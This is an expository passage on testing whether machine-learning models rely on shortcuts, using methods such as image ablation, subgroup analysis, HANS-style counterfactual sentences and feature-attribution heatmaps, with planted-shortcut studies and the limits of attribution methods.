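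The cleaning also removes questions on which the image helped. GPT-5.1 got 456 microscopy questions right without images and about 641 with them, so it got at least 185 right only with the image. It correctly answered about 37 of the 240 questions that remained after cleaning. The cleaning must therefore have removed roughly 150 questions that GPT-5.1 got right only with the image, because one of the Gemini models had answered them without it. This selection partly explains the low scores after cleaning. Asadi and colleagues say that people should use cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

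### Doing without the image and ignoring it

Results on the cleaned version of MMMU-Pro are good evidence that these models do use images. None of the three had answered any of the 428 remaining questions correctly without an image, but with images they got 67–73% right, which is too many to be explained by luck.

A model that can answer without the image may still use it when it is there, just as a doctor who suspects pneumonia from a patient's notes might still look at the X-ray. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images. When a model answers correctly both with and without the image, the output alone does not show whether the model used the image when it was there, so *Mirage Probes* (2026) examines the network's internal activity.

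The text-only model that beat the radiologists is even weaker evidence about other models. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) points out that a model trained on part of the input is a different model from one trained on all of it. The partial-input model's success shows that the part contains enough to predict the answer, but not that the full model relies on it. The full model can be run on partial inputs instead, but these are unlike the inputs it was trained on, and its behaviour may be a reaction to that difference.

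Substituting another real image avoids some of this strangeness. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, paired each question in turn with its own image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from a different field. For an X-ray question, the same-field substitute could be another patient's X-ray. If the two X-rays call for different answers and the model gives the same one, it isn't using the differences between them. The tester has to check that the answers should differ. An audit of the group's training pairs found 2 in 3,000 where the substitute plausibly showed what the question asked about.

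Ten models gave mirage answers to between 45.0% and 88.2% of the questions with black or wrong images. Across ten fields, the correct image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points, so a radiologist can learn very little from a model's average over many kinds of image.

Ahmed and colleagues also explain why ordinary training permits this. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer, and let H stand for the uncertainty that remains about the answer. The lowest average penalty a model can reach is H(A | Q, V) if it uses the image and H(A | Q) if it ignores it. The difference,

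H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose a question's wording makes "yes" 99% likely and the image settles the matter. Ignoring the image then costs only 0.08 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if the wording leaves the chances even.

### Splitting the test set by a suspected confounder

A tester cannot remove some features, such as a tumour's general appearance on a microscope slide, and still have a usable input. But the tester can group the test cases so that the suspected feature is the same within each group, then measure performance in each group. Scoring the pneumonia network within each hospital was a test of this kind.

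Muhammad Dawood and colleagues applied it to models that predict a tumour's molecular properties, called biomarkers, from images of stained tissue. Their study covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026). Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*, which includes the group's replies to reviewers, describes the design. For each biomarker, they first identified the others that occurred with it more or less often than chance would predict. Then they measured how well a model ranked patients overall and within subgroups that shared one of these biomarkers, a tumour grade or a similar number of mutations. They also ran permutation tests, which repeatedly shuffle the data at random to estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed.

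In colorectal cancer, mutations of the gene BRAF often occur together with microsatellite instability, a condition in which errors build up in repetitive stretches of DNA, so a model could predict the mutations quite well by detecting the instability. When the group split the patients by one of these properties, the AUC for predicting the other dropped substantially. Confusing the two could lead to the wrong treatment, because the instability predicts a good response to certain immunotherapies, while BRAF mutations call for drugs that target the mutation.

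Models might also rely on tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks. The group trained models on endometrial cancer patients from one US collection, TCGA, to predict mutations of the gene TP53, and tested them on patients from another, CPTAC.

| Model and patients | AUC, all tumours | AUC, high-grade tumours only |
|---|---|---|
| One biomarker at a time, TCGA | 0.83 | 0.77 |
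| One biomarker at a time, CPTAC | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Several biomarkers at once, TCGA | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Several biomarkers at once, CPTAC | 0.74 | 0.60 |

A different TP53 model fell from 0.70 on TCGA's high-grade tumours to 0.36 on CPTAC's, which is worse than chance. Dawood and colleagues attribute this to grade, because TP53 mutations were more common in high-grade tumours in TCGA but less common in CPTAC. That explanation seems incomplete, because a model that relied on grade alone should score about 0.5 among tumours of the same grade. Unless the group was small enough for chance to explain the 0.36, the model must have used some other feature whose association with TP53 mutations was reversed in the new patients.

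A lower score within a subgroup doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut. Tumours of the same grade resemble each other, so they may be harder to rank even for a model that relies on genuine signs of the mutation. For breast cancer, the group also trained separate models within each grade, and the AUC for TP53 fell from 0.84 to about 0.73, but each of these models had fewer patients to learn from. After a reviewer wondered whether differences between populations were responsible, the group repeated the analysis on 717 White patients and found the same pattern. The AUC for the oestrogen receptor, a protein that guides hormone treatment, fell from 0.85 overall to 0.66 among grade 1 tumours.

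University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that grade alone predicted some biomarkers with a score of around 75%, while the AI systems scored just over 80%. Similar scores do not prove that the AI systems rely on grade, just as a text-only model's success does not prove that another model ignores images. But the pathologist already knows the grade, so for those biomarkers the AI systems add only about five points. Dawood and colleagues conclude that such systems may help to select patients for molecular testing but should not replace it.

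Subgroup tests work only for recorded properties and need enough patients in each group, including unusual groups such as patients with a BRAF mutation but no microsatellite instability.

### Sentences built to defeat a shortcut

When unusual cases are too rare, a tester can make them. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) made such cases for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). They suspected that language models were using three crude rules, each of which predicts that the hypothesis follows.

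| Rule: the hypothesis follows if it | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| is an unbroken run of words in the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

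There was reason to suspect that models relied on the word-overlap rule. In MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs commonly used to train them, 2,158 examples supported the rule and only 261 contradicted it, so a model could follow it and rarely be wrong.

Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs. For each rule, they wrote five templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 pairs from each. They chose the vocabulary so that every sentence would be plausible, because a model could otherwise have rejected "The book read the student" just because books don't read.

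The group tested four models trained on MNLI. The best known was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, which scored 84% on ordinary MNLI questions. On HANS, all four were nearly always right when the rule agreed with the correct answer. In the conflict cases, their scores were mostly below 10%. Guessing would have given 50%, and the scores should have been closer to that if the sentences had simply been too difficult for the models. People recruited online also found HANS harder than MNLI, but they were about equally accurate on pairs where the hypothesis followed (75%) and pairs where it did not (77%).

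HANS scores alone cannot distinguish a model that uses word overlap from one that answers "it follows" to every short, artificial sentence, because every hypothesis in HANS uses only words from its premise. The good results on MNLI show that the models don't always give that answer, but they might still give it for sentences like these. BERT's accuracy also varied by type of pair. It was right on 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second, and on none of those that swapped subject and object.

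BERT still fails this test after ordinary training. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT got 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% of the conflict cases right for the three rules. At first, size alone did not seem to solve the problem either. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites an experiment in which GPT-3, a much larger model, performed about as well on HANS as a relative of BERT after both had trained on MNLI.

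HANS has been public since 2019, so current models may have been trained on its sentences. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis avoided this in November 2026 by making new sentence pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September. For 148 of the pairs, their instructions ruled out the best-known verbal cues, such as a "not" in a hypothesis that contradicts the premise. Eight recent language models, including Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, got 93–98% of these pairs right. They scored lower, between 51% and 78%, on ANLI, an older set that people wrote to fool language models. All but Grok answered without first reasoning in writing, which may have lowered their scores.

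Current models can therefore draw many of these inferences without the cues, but they can also exploit cues when better evidence is missing. The study included another 168 new pairs in the style of MNLI, with its usual cues. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun, the models kept 50–75% of their above-chance performance on the MNLI-style pairs and 37–57% on the pairs without cues. They also tested seven models with everything except nouns and verbs deleted, which removes words like "not". These models kept less on the MNLI-style pairs (42–59%) than on the pairs without cues (62–74%).

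None of this shows whether the models follow the cue or the evidence when an intact sentence contains both. Pairs without cues test whether a model can do the task without them. To find out which it follows, the tester has to make the cue and the evidence point to different answers.

### Changing one feature and keeping the rest

A more controlled method is to edit a single feature of a real example. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, began with a model that saw only the hypothesis. It correctly labelled 70% of the sentence pairs in SNLI, another inference dataset, while a model that saw both sentences correctly labelled 91%. Many people would have concluded that the second model relied mostly on cues in the hypothesis.

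To test whether models used the premise, Srikanth and Rudinger kept the hypothesis fixed and rewrote the premise so that the correct answer changed. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the original premise, she was walking the ox in a green field. In the new one, the ox was carrying her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis now followed. They edited 300 SNLI pairs and another 300 from a related task, choosing examples that a simpler model had answered correctly. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would have kept its old answer and been wrong.

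The full model was right on 76–90% of the SNLI pairs for five of the six kinds of edit. For the sixth, which changed a hypothesis that might or might not be true into one that had to be true, it was right on only 42%. These results are strong evidence that the model used the premise, but weaker evidence that it reasoned well, because BERT's word-overlap rule also uses the premise.

Any edit can introduce a new cue. A rewritten premise might contain words that give away the new answer, so Srikanth and Rudinger tested a simple model, based on words and short phrases, on the edited pairs. It got only 16% right on the SNLI part, which makes obvious giveaway words unlikely, though subtler cues could remain.

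Crude edits can also distort a model's answers in ways unrelated to the missing information. After Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted the nouns from MNLI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the pairs, compared with 52% before. Measured by raw accuracy, it kept only 22% of its above-chance performance. To cancel any constant preference for one answer, the researchers then subtracted each answer's average score over all the pairs from its score on each pair, and the figure rose to 49%. More than half of the apparent dependence on nouns remained, but a good part of the drop had come from the model's shift towards one answer.

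Image edits need similar care because a black rectangle over a hospital marker is itself a strange new feature. One precaution is a control edit of the same size. Suppose a tester pastes Mount Sinai's metal token onto films from the NIH and the pneumonia network's output rises by 0.20 on average. If a plain grey patch in the same place raises it by 0.05, only about 0.15 of the 0.20 rise is due to the token's appearance. The tester should also remove the token from Mount Sinai's films.

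If removing the token does not change the network's output, the network may still be using the hospital as a feature. Traces of the hospital can be spread over most of a film, as they were in the NIH films, so a tester may have to change several regions at once or process the whole film in another hospital's style.

### Shortcuts that nobody thought to test

A model can pass all these tests and still rely on a shortcut that none of them checks for. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) gives an example in which testing each part of the input separately does not reveal the shortcut. The premise contains one code word, the hypothesis contains another, and the pair determines the answer. When the premise contains A, for example, B in the hypothesis means that the hypothesis follows from the premise, F means that it contradicts the premise, and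 D means neither. A model given only one of the sentences can do no better than chance, but a model given both can get every answer right from the code words alone.

Feng and colleagues found a milder version in SNLI. A BERT model given only the hypothesis was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, cutting the model's errors by 15%. In one case the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". The model correctly answered that the hypothesis contradicted the premise, apparently because children near cameras in the training data were usually smiling. They conclude that it is infeasible to list every shortcut a model could use.

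## Finding which parts of the input a decision depended on

The tests in the previous section work only for shortcuts that a tester has thought of. Attribution methods can suggest others. They score each part of an input, such as a word or a patch of an image, by how much it contributed to the output. With images, researchers usually colour the picture by score to make a heatmap, then look for high scores in places that should not matter.

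Methods differ in how they define a part's share, so they can give different scores for the same decision even when nobody has made a mistake. Anyone reading a heatmap therefore needs to know which method produced it.

### How the main methods assign scores

Occlusion covers one part of the input and measures the change in the output. The score of part i is

A(i) = f(x) − f(x without i),

where f(x) is the model's output for the full input x. If covering a corner of an X-ray lowers the probability of pneumonia from 0.90 to 0.60, the corner scores 0.30. Something has to fill the gap, though, and the choice of filling affects the score. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, compared silence with random noise as fillings for deleted stretches of sound. Silence gave better results for a model that detects speech,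 music and dogs, and noise gave better results for one that counts drum beats.

Gradient methods calculate ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output f changes as pixel i gets brighter. A calculation much like the one used in training gives this rate for every pixel at once. But the gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, so when the output is already at its maximum, the gradient can be zero even for the pixels that produced that output.

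Several methods try to make gradients more informative. SmoothGrad averages them over many copies of the input with random noise added. Grad-CAM uses them to weight the activity in a late layer of the network, which gives a coarse map of regions. Integrated gradients adds them up along a straight path from a baseline input b, often an all-black picture, to the real input:

(xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα.

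As α goes from 0 to 1, the picture fades in from black. The scores add up to the output for the picture minus the output for the black baseline.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, needs no access to the network's interior. It divides the input into parts that people can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. Then it makes many copies with random parts missing, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula g to the results. In the usual version, g adds up one weight for each part still present, and the software chooses weights that make

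Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]²

as small as possible. The sum runs over the altered copies z, and π(z) gives more importance to copies that resemble the original. The weights in g are the attributions.

Dividing the input into parts limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". No patch explains that decision, because the sepia tone covers the whole picture.

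Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in the 1950s as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. With n parts, the score of part i is

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of the other parts, |S| is the number of parts in S, and v(S) is the output when only those parts are present. The Shapley value of part i is the average change in the output when part i is added, over all possible orders of adding the parts one at a time to an empty input.

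An exact calculation is rarely practical. An X-ray divided into 49 regions, for example, has 2⁴⁹, or about 563 trillion, combinations, so programs estimate the values from a sample of them. One program, Kernel SHAP, fits a linear formula as LIME does, but with weights that depend on how many parts are missing and with constraints on what the scores must add up to. Bolaños and colleagues dropped one of these constraints because it made their results significantly worse.

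Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and works backwards. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, relied on it for the experiments described below. In its basic form, every unit in a layer receives an amount of relevance R and divides it among the units that fed into it:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ.

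In this formula, aᵢ is the activity of unit i and wᵢⱼ is the weight on its connection to unit j. If a unit has 8 points of relevance to pass back and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its activity, those inputs get 6 and 2 points. The scores that reach the pixels add up to the model's output, so ΣRₚ = f(x). LRP divides up the output that the model gave, whereas a gradient describes how the output would change if the input changed.

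### A film with both a lesion and a marker

Suppose a model outputs 1, meaning "sick", if an X-ray shows a lesion or a certain hospital marker, and 0 if it shows neither. One X-ray shows both.

Occlusion can miss features that a model's output depends on. Suppose a model outputs 1 when an image contains a lesion, a marker or both. If both are present, covering either one leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives each a score of 1 − 1 = 0, even though the output depends on them.

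Shapley values average each part's contribution over the two orders in which the parts can be put back. If the lesion comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and the marker adds nothing. If the marker comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and the lesion adds nothing. Each part therefore scores (1 + 0)/2 = ½.

The gradient methods disagree in the same way. Let the lesion and marker each have a strength between 0 and 1, and let the output be their sum, capped at 1. On this film the sum is 2, which is above the cap, so both gradients are zero. Integrated gradients follows the path from an empty film to this one. The output rises along that path until both strengths reach ½, so the method attributes ½ of the output to each part.

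LIME's result depends on π. If all four combinations of lesion and marker count equally, the best weights are ⅔ each. The formula then gives ⅔ for a film with one part and 1⅓ for the film with both, although the model outputs 1 in each case. If the film with both parts counts far more than the films with one, the weights fall towards ½.

Other models also get Shapley scores of one half, including some that would lead to very different decisions about patients, so these scores don't establish that Shapley values are right and occlusion is wrong.

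| How the model combines the two | Output, lesion only | Output, marker only | Output, both | Occlusion scores on the film with both | Shapley values on the film with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| Both are necessary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Each adds half | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

If either part is enough, the model will call healthy people sick when their films have the marker. If both are necessary, it will miss sick people whose films lack the marker. Occlusion distinguishes the three models in this example, though its scores of zero could also come from a model that ignores both parts. The simplest way to find out what the model does is to run it on a film with only a lesion and one with only a marker.

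### Shortcuts that attribution helped to find

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier labelled 94% of held-out messages correctly, but this score did not reveal that it relied on accidental patterns in the dataset. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. When the group removed the message headers, the classifier used the names of frequent contributors instead.

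In their better-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and wanted to see whether people would notice the result. Biecek and Samek instead retell the experiment as LIME revealing that a seemingly accurate classifier relied on snow in the background.

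Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were correct, but the classifier had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same predictions, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

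This is a large change, but the students also saw the pictures a second time, and no comparison group saw them twice without explanations. Snow is also easy to recognise once a heatmap highlights it. The experiment is good evidence that attribution helps people notice an obvious shortcut, but the newsgroup classifier is better evidence that attribution can reveal a shortcut the researchers did not put there.

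The horse classifier mentioned earlier in connection with Biecek and Samek was also a real discovery. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small patches of a picture. Both recognised horses very well. LRP's heatmaps for the deep network highlighted the horse and rider, while those for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source.

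The group then tested the suspicion by changing the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" output but left the deep network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". The Fisher vector classifier was therefore the one that used the tag, although people often tell the story as one about deep learning.

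People had to look at heatmaps one by one to find the tag, which is impractical for a large collection. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed SpRAy, which calculates a heatmap for every picture of a class, measures how alike the heatmaps are, and groups similar ones using a standard technique called spectral clustering. The technique produces numbers called eigenvalues, and a large gap between neighbouring values suggests how many groups there are. A person then examines a few pictures from each group instead of the whole collection.

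SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures. In one, the relevance was on a horse and rider, and in another it was on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, one of upright pictures and one of wide ones, it was on the tag, which the researchers already knew the classifier used as a shortcut.

It then found a new one in the deep network. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the edges of the others. In aeroplane pictures, the padding was mostly plain blue, and one group of heatmaps showed high relevance there. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this. Colour at the edge of a heatmap is harder to dismiss as noise when a whole group of heatmaps has it in the same place.

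A more recent study, by Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University (*Communications Materials*, October 2026), examined two deep networks with similar accuracy. According to Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates*, the networks had to estimate the proportions of two crystal structures in a titanium alloy from X-ray diffraction patterns, which record how a material scatters X-rays. An expert would identify the structures from Bragg reflections, the strong signals that layers of atoms produce at particular angles.

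Both networks first trained on ordinary photographs, and one also trained on simulated diffraction patterns. The group then trained both on 250 patterns from real experiments, and both did well on conventional tests. Heatmaps of the regions that influenced the predictions, along with tests of robustness to altered data, showed that only the network trained on simulated patterns relied on the Bragg reflections, while the other relied on background texture and pixel noise. The agreement between the heatmaps and the robustness tests matters because a heatmap alone can mislead in several ways.

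### Does the heatmap depend on what the model learned?

A convincing heatmap is poor evidence that an attribution method works. When a model answers "dog", a heatmap that outlines the dog looks like a good explanation, but a simple program that marks edges in the image would also outline the dog, without using the model.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heatmaps by replacing a trained network's parameters with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that explains its decisions should change. They also compared heatmaps from networks trained on the correct labels with heatmaps from networks trained on randomly shuffled labels.

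Heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the researchers randomised the network's parameters. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation barely changed until the randomisation reached the layers closest to the input. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. Its heatmaps tend to be crisp and attractive, but much of their appearance seems to come from the input image.

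A method that fails this check is a bad choice for finding wrong reasons, because it would produce much the same heatmap for a model that had learned nothing. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since heatmaps could change completely with the parameters and still highlight parts of the input that the decision didn't depend on.

### Planting a shortcut and looking for it

To check whether an attribution is correct, a tester needs a model whose reasons are already known. One way to make one is to plant a shortcut in its training data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* to study the case where an engineer receives a trained model and does not know what might be wrong with it.

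They used three sets of images: hand X-rays for estimating the maturity of a child's bones, knee X-rays for grading arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The hand set had 12,282 training images in five categories, from infancy to after puberty. To plant a shortcut, they altered all the training images in one category. In the hand set, for example, they added the hospital tag "MGH" to every pre-puberty X-ray. In other versions, they added stripes or blurred the background.

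A network trained on the altered data may not use the shortcut, so the researchers tested whether each model did. They took untagged images that a model had not classified as pre-puberty, added the tag, and measured the fraction that the model then classified as pre-puberty. This fraction was the model's "spurious score". A model counted as relying on the shortcut if it scored above 0.85, and as clean if it scored below 0.10 for every shortcut and category.

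For a model that relies on the tag, the group defined the ideal heatmap of a tagged film as one that highlights only the tag. They then compared heatmaps using SSIM, a measure of how similar two images look. By their rule of thumb, 0.2–0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. These are the averages for the hand X-rays with the tag:

| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
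|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged films, and the ideal (known-signal measure) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Shortcut model and clean model, both on untagged films (cause-for-concern measure) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Shortcut model and clean model, both on tagged films (false-alarm measure) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Clean model on tagged films, and the ideal for a shortcut model (second false-alarm measure) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

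On the known-signal measure, all four methods could locate the tag when it was present. An engineer who already suspected the tag could choose tagged films, generate an explanation of the pre-puberty output, and see the tag highlighted.

An engineer who did not suspect the tag might look only at untagged films. The cause-for-concern measure covers this case. A high value means that the shortcut model's heatmaps look too much like a clean model's for the engineer to notice a problem. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown tag. Their evidence is convincing for guided backpropagation, which had a similarity of 0.75. For the other three methods, the similarity is weak by the group's own rule of thumb, so the heatmaps did differ. That difference may still not help the engineer, who has no clean model for comparison and would not know that an odd heatmap of a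 hand means the model relies on a tag.

The false alarms are more worrying, because the clean models' heatmaps resembled the ideal map for a model that relies on the tag, even though adding the tag did not change these models' answers. In the dog photographs, plain gradients came closer to this ideal for the clean model (0.76) than for the model that used the tag (0.71). Guided backpropagation was best at highlighting a known tag in all three sets of images, but it also had the highest false-alarm scores. Both results are probably due to the method highlighting sharp edges, which are common in a printed tag.

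A highlighted tag is stronger evidence that a model relies on the tag if the method rarely highlights it in models that don't. Suppose one model in five relies on the tag, and a method highlights it in 80% of those models and in 50% of the others. Among 100 models, the method highlights the tag in 16 that rely on it and 40 that do not, so only 29% of the models with a highlighted tag rely on it. If the method highlighted the tag in just 5% of the models that do not rely on it, the figure would be 80%.

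Some of the false alarms may have been partly correct. The spurious score counts only changes in the predicted category, whereas a heatmap explains a numerical output. A tag could lower a clean model's confidence without changing its answer, and an accurate heatmap would then give the tag some weight.

The blurred background was the hardest shortcut for every attribution method to detect. None reliably showed that a model depended on it, even when the researchers knew about the blur and looked for it. Sepia photographs pose the same difficulty. A heatmap that highlights the background doesn't show whether the model uses the grass or its blur.

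The group also tested two approaches that do not assign scores to parts of the input. TCAV uses the network's internal activity to measure how sensitive an output is to a concept the user chooses, such as "hospital tag". It detected the tag and stripes when the researchers tested for them, but its scores for medical concepts did not reveal that a model was using something else. The second approach, ranking the training examples by their influence on a prediction, also helped only when the tester started from an image containing the shortcut.

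Finally, 200 people judged dog-breed models by rating whether they would recommend each one, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV results, influential training examples or no explanation. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told only some participants about possible shortcuts.

Without explanations, uninformed participants gave both the clean and the defective model a median rating of 4. With SmoothGrad heatmaps, they gave the clean model 4 and the defective one 3. The heatmaps apparently made them a little more cautious, but a rating of 3 indicates only indecision. Participants informed about possible shortcuts also gave the defective model 3 when they used SmoothGrad. Only informed participants using TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

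These results can be reconciled with the husky experiment because the people in the dog-breed study had a harder task. The students in the husky experiment saw pictures that contained snow, and many already suspected that the classifier was relying on it. In the dog-breed study, most of the explanations did not help people enough.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heatmaps can contain evidence of a shortcut even when people do not notice it. They also criticised the similarity measures. In a simple test with computer-drawn shapes, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, nearly as high as the 1.000 for perfect heatmaps. A score on that measure therefore means little without a useless method's score for comparison.

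They instead trained a second classifier to predict from an explanation whether it came from a model with a shortcut. To do this, they built 100 models with a planted shortcut and 100 without it. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each type and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. The EDS is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 means it did no better than guessing.

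| Planted shortcut | EDS of heatmaps, flat shapes (dSprites) | EDS of heatmaps, three-dimensional scenes (3dshapes) |
|---|---|---|
| Small square in a corner | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Vertical stripe | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Noise over the whole image | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The heatmaps came from integrated gradients. In the three-dimensional scenes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even on images without the shortcut from classes that had never appeared with it. For the flat shapes, accuracy on such images was only 59% to 69%. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in the heatmaps for the three-dimensional scenes that would have revealed the shortcut to a person.

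This is strong evidence that a shortcut can leave traces throughout a model's explanations, but weaker evidence that anyone can detect an unknown shortcut this way. Each classifier learned from 140 models, half of which contained the shortcut it later had to detect. An engineer with one suspicious model would have to guess the shortcut before producing such training data. A classifier trained on many kinds of planted shortcut might recognise a new one, but this experiment did not test that.

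Bolaños and colleagues had more encouraging results with an audible shortcut. They took speech recordings labelled by emotion and added coughs at random places in those labelled "happy". On test recordings, a model trained on the original data had an AUC of 0.761 for recognising happiness. With the coughs added, the AUC rose to 0.943.

To explain the model's decisions, the researchers divided each recording into segments of a tenth of a second, masked random stretches, and recorded the model's outputs. They trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on these outputs to estimate each segment's importance. Random forests had worked better than linear formulas in the group's other tests, probably because they can represent segments that matter only in combination. The importance scores had an average AUC of 0.92 for ranking segments with a cough above those without.

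Bolaños and colleagues say that such explanations would reveal the problem to a developer who did not know about it. This seems likely, because anyone who played back the top-ranked segments would hear coughing. But the researchers did not test this with listeners, and a faint hum throughout the happy recordings would be harder to notice.

For one recording, they also ran the method on the model trained without added coughs. The most important segment contained the word "great", with smaller peaks at "right", "fully approve" and "wonderful". The cough also got some weight. They consider this reasonable, since the model's training data probably contained very few coughs and the cough may really have shifted its output a little. This is a small example of the false-alarm problem, and comparing the two models' curves makes it much easier to interpret.

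Their benchmark also casts doubt on a common test of attribution methods. When the correct attribution is unknown, researchers often delete the highest-scoring parts of an input and measure how far the output falls. On the drum recordings, SHAP ranked best by this test but worst when Bolaños and colleagues compared the scores with the known positions of the drum beats.

### A mathematical limit

Better software cannot remove all of these problems. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that many attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at answering questions about how a model behaves. Their result covers methods with two properties, which they call completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. Linearity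 means that the scores for a sum of models are the sum of the scores for each model. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

A model with a single input shows the cause of the problem. Suppose the output depends only on the brightness of a marker, from 0 to 1. The output is 0.2 at the baseline brightness of 0 and 0.7 at a brightness of 1, the marker's brightness on the film in question. Completeness then requires the marker's score to be 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, regardless of the output at brightnesses between 0 and 1.

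As the marker brightens, model A's output rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.7, while model B's rises to 0.9 at a brightness of 0.9 and then falls to 0.7. Dimming the marker slightly would lower A's output and raise B's, but the marker scores 0.5 in both. Any rule that uses the score to predict whether dimming lowers the output must make the same prediction for both models, so it is wrong about one of them. Over pairs of models like these, the rule's hit rate equals its false-alarm rate, which is no better than tossing a coin.

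Bilodeau and colleagues showed that the difficulty extends to models with many inputs, provided the family of possible models is flexible enough to bend in this way, as neural networks easily are. The theorem also applies to attempts to identify features that a model should not be using.

Attributions can still be useful. The theorem proves only that they can fail for some models in a flexible family, and a particular trained network may behave much more regularly than model B. Researchers easily located both the tag and the coughs when they knew where to look. If a method has found planted shortcuts in similar networks, that is a reason to trust it despite the theorem, but only for shortcuts like the planted ones.

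A tester can also avoid the problem by deciding exactly what they want to know and running the model to find out. At a brightness of 0.95, model A outputs 0.675 and model B outputs 0.8, so one extra run answers a question that the attribution could not. With thousands of inputs, the tester may need many more runs and has to choose which changes to test. Heatmaps can help with that choice.

### From a place on the heatmap to a reason

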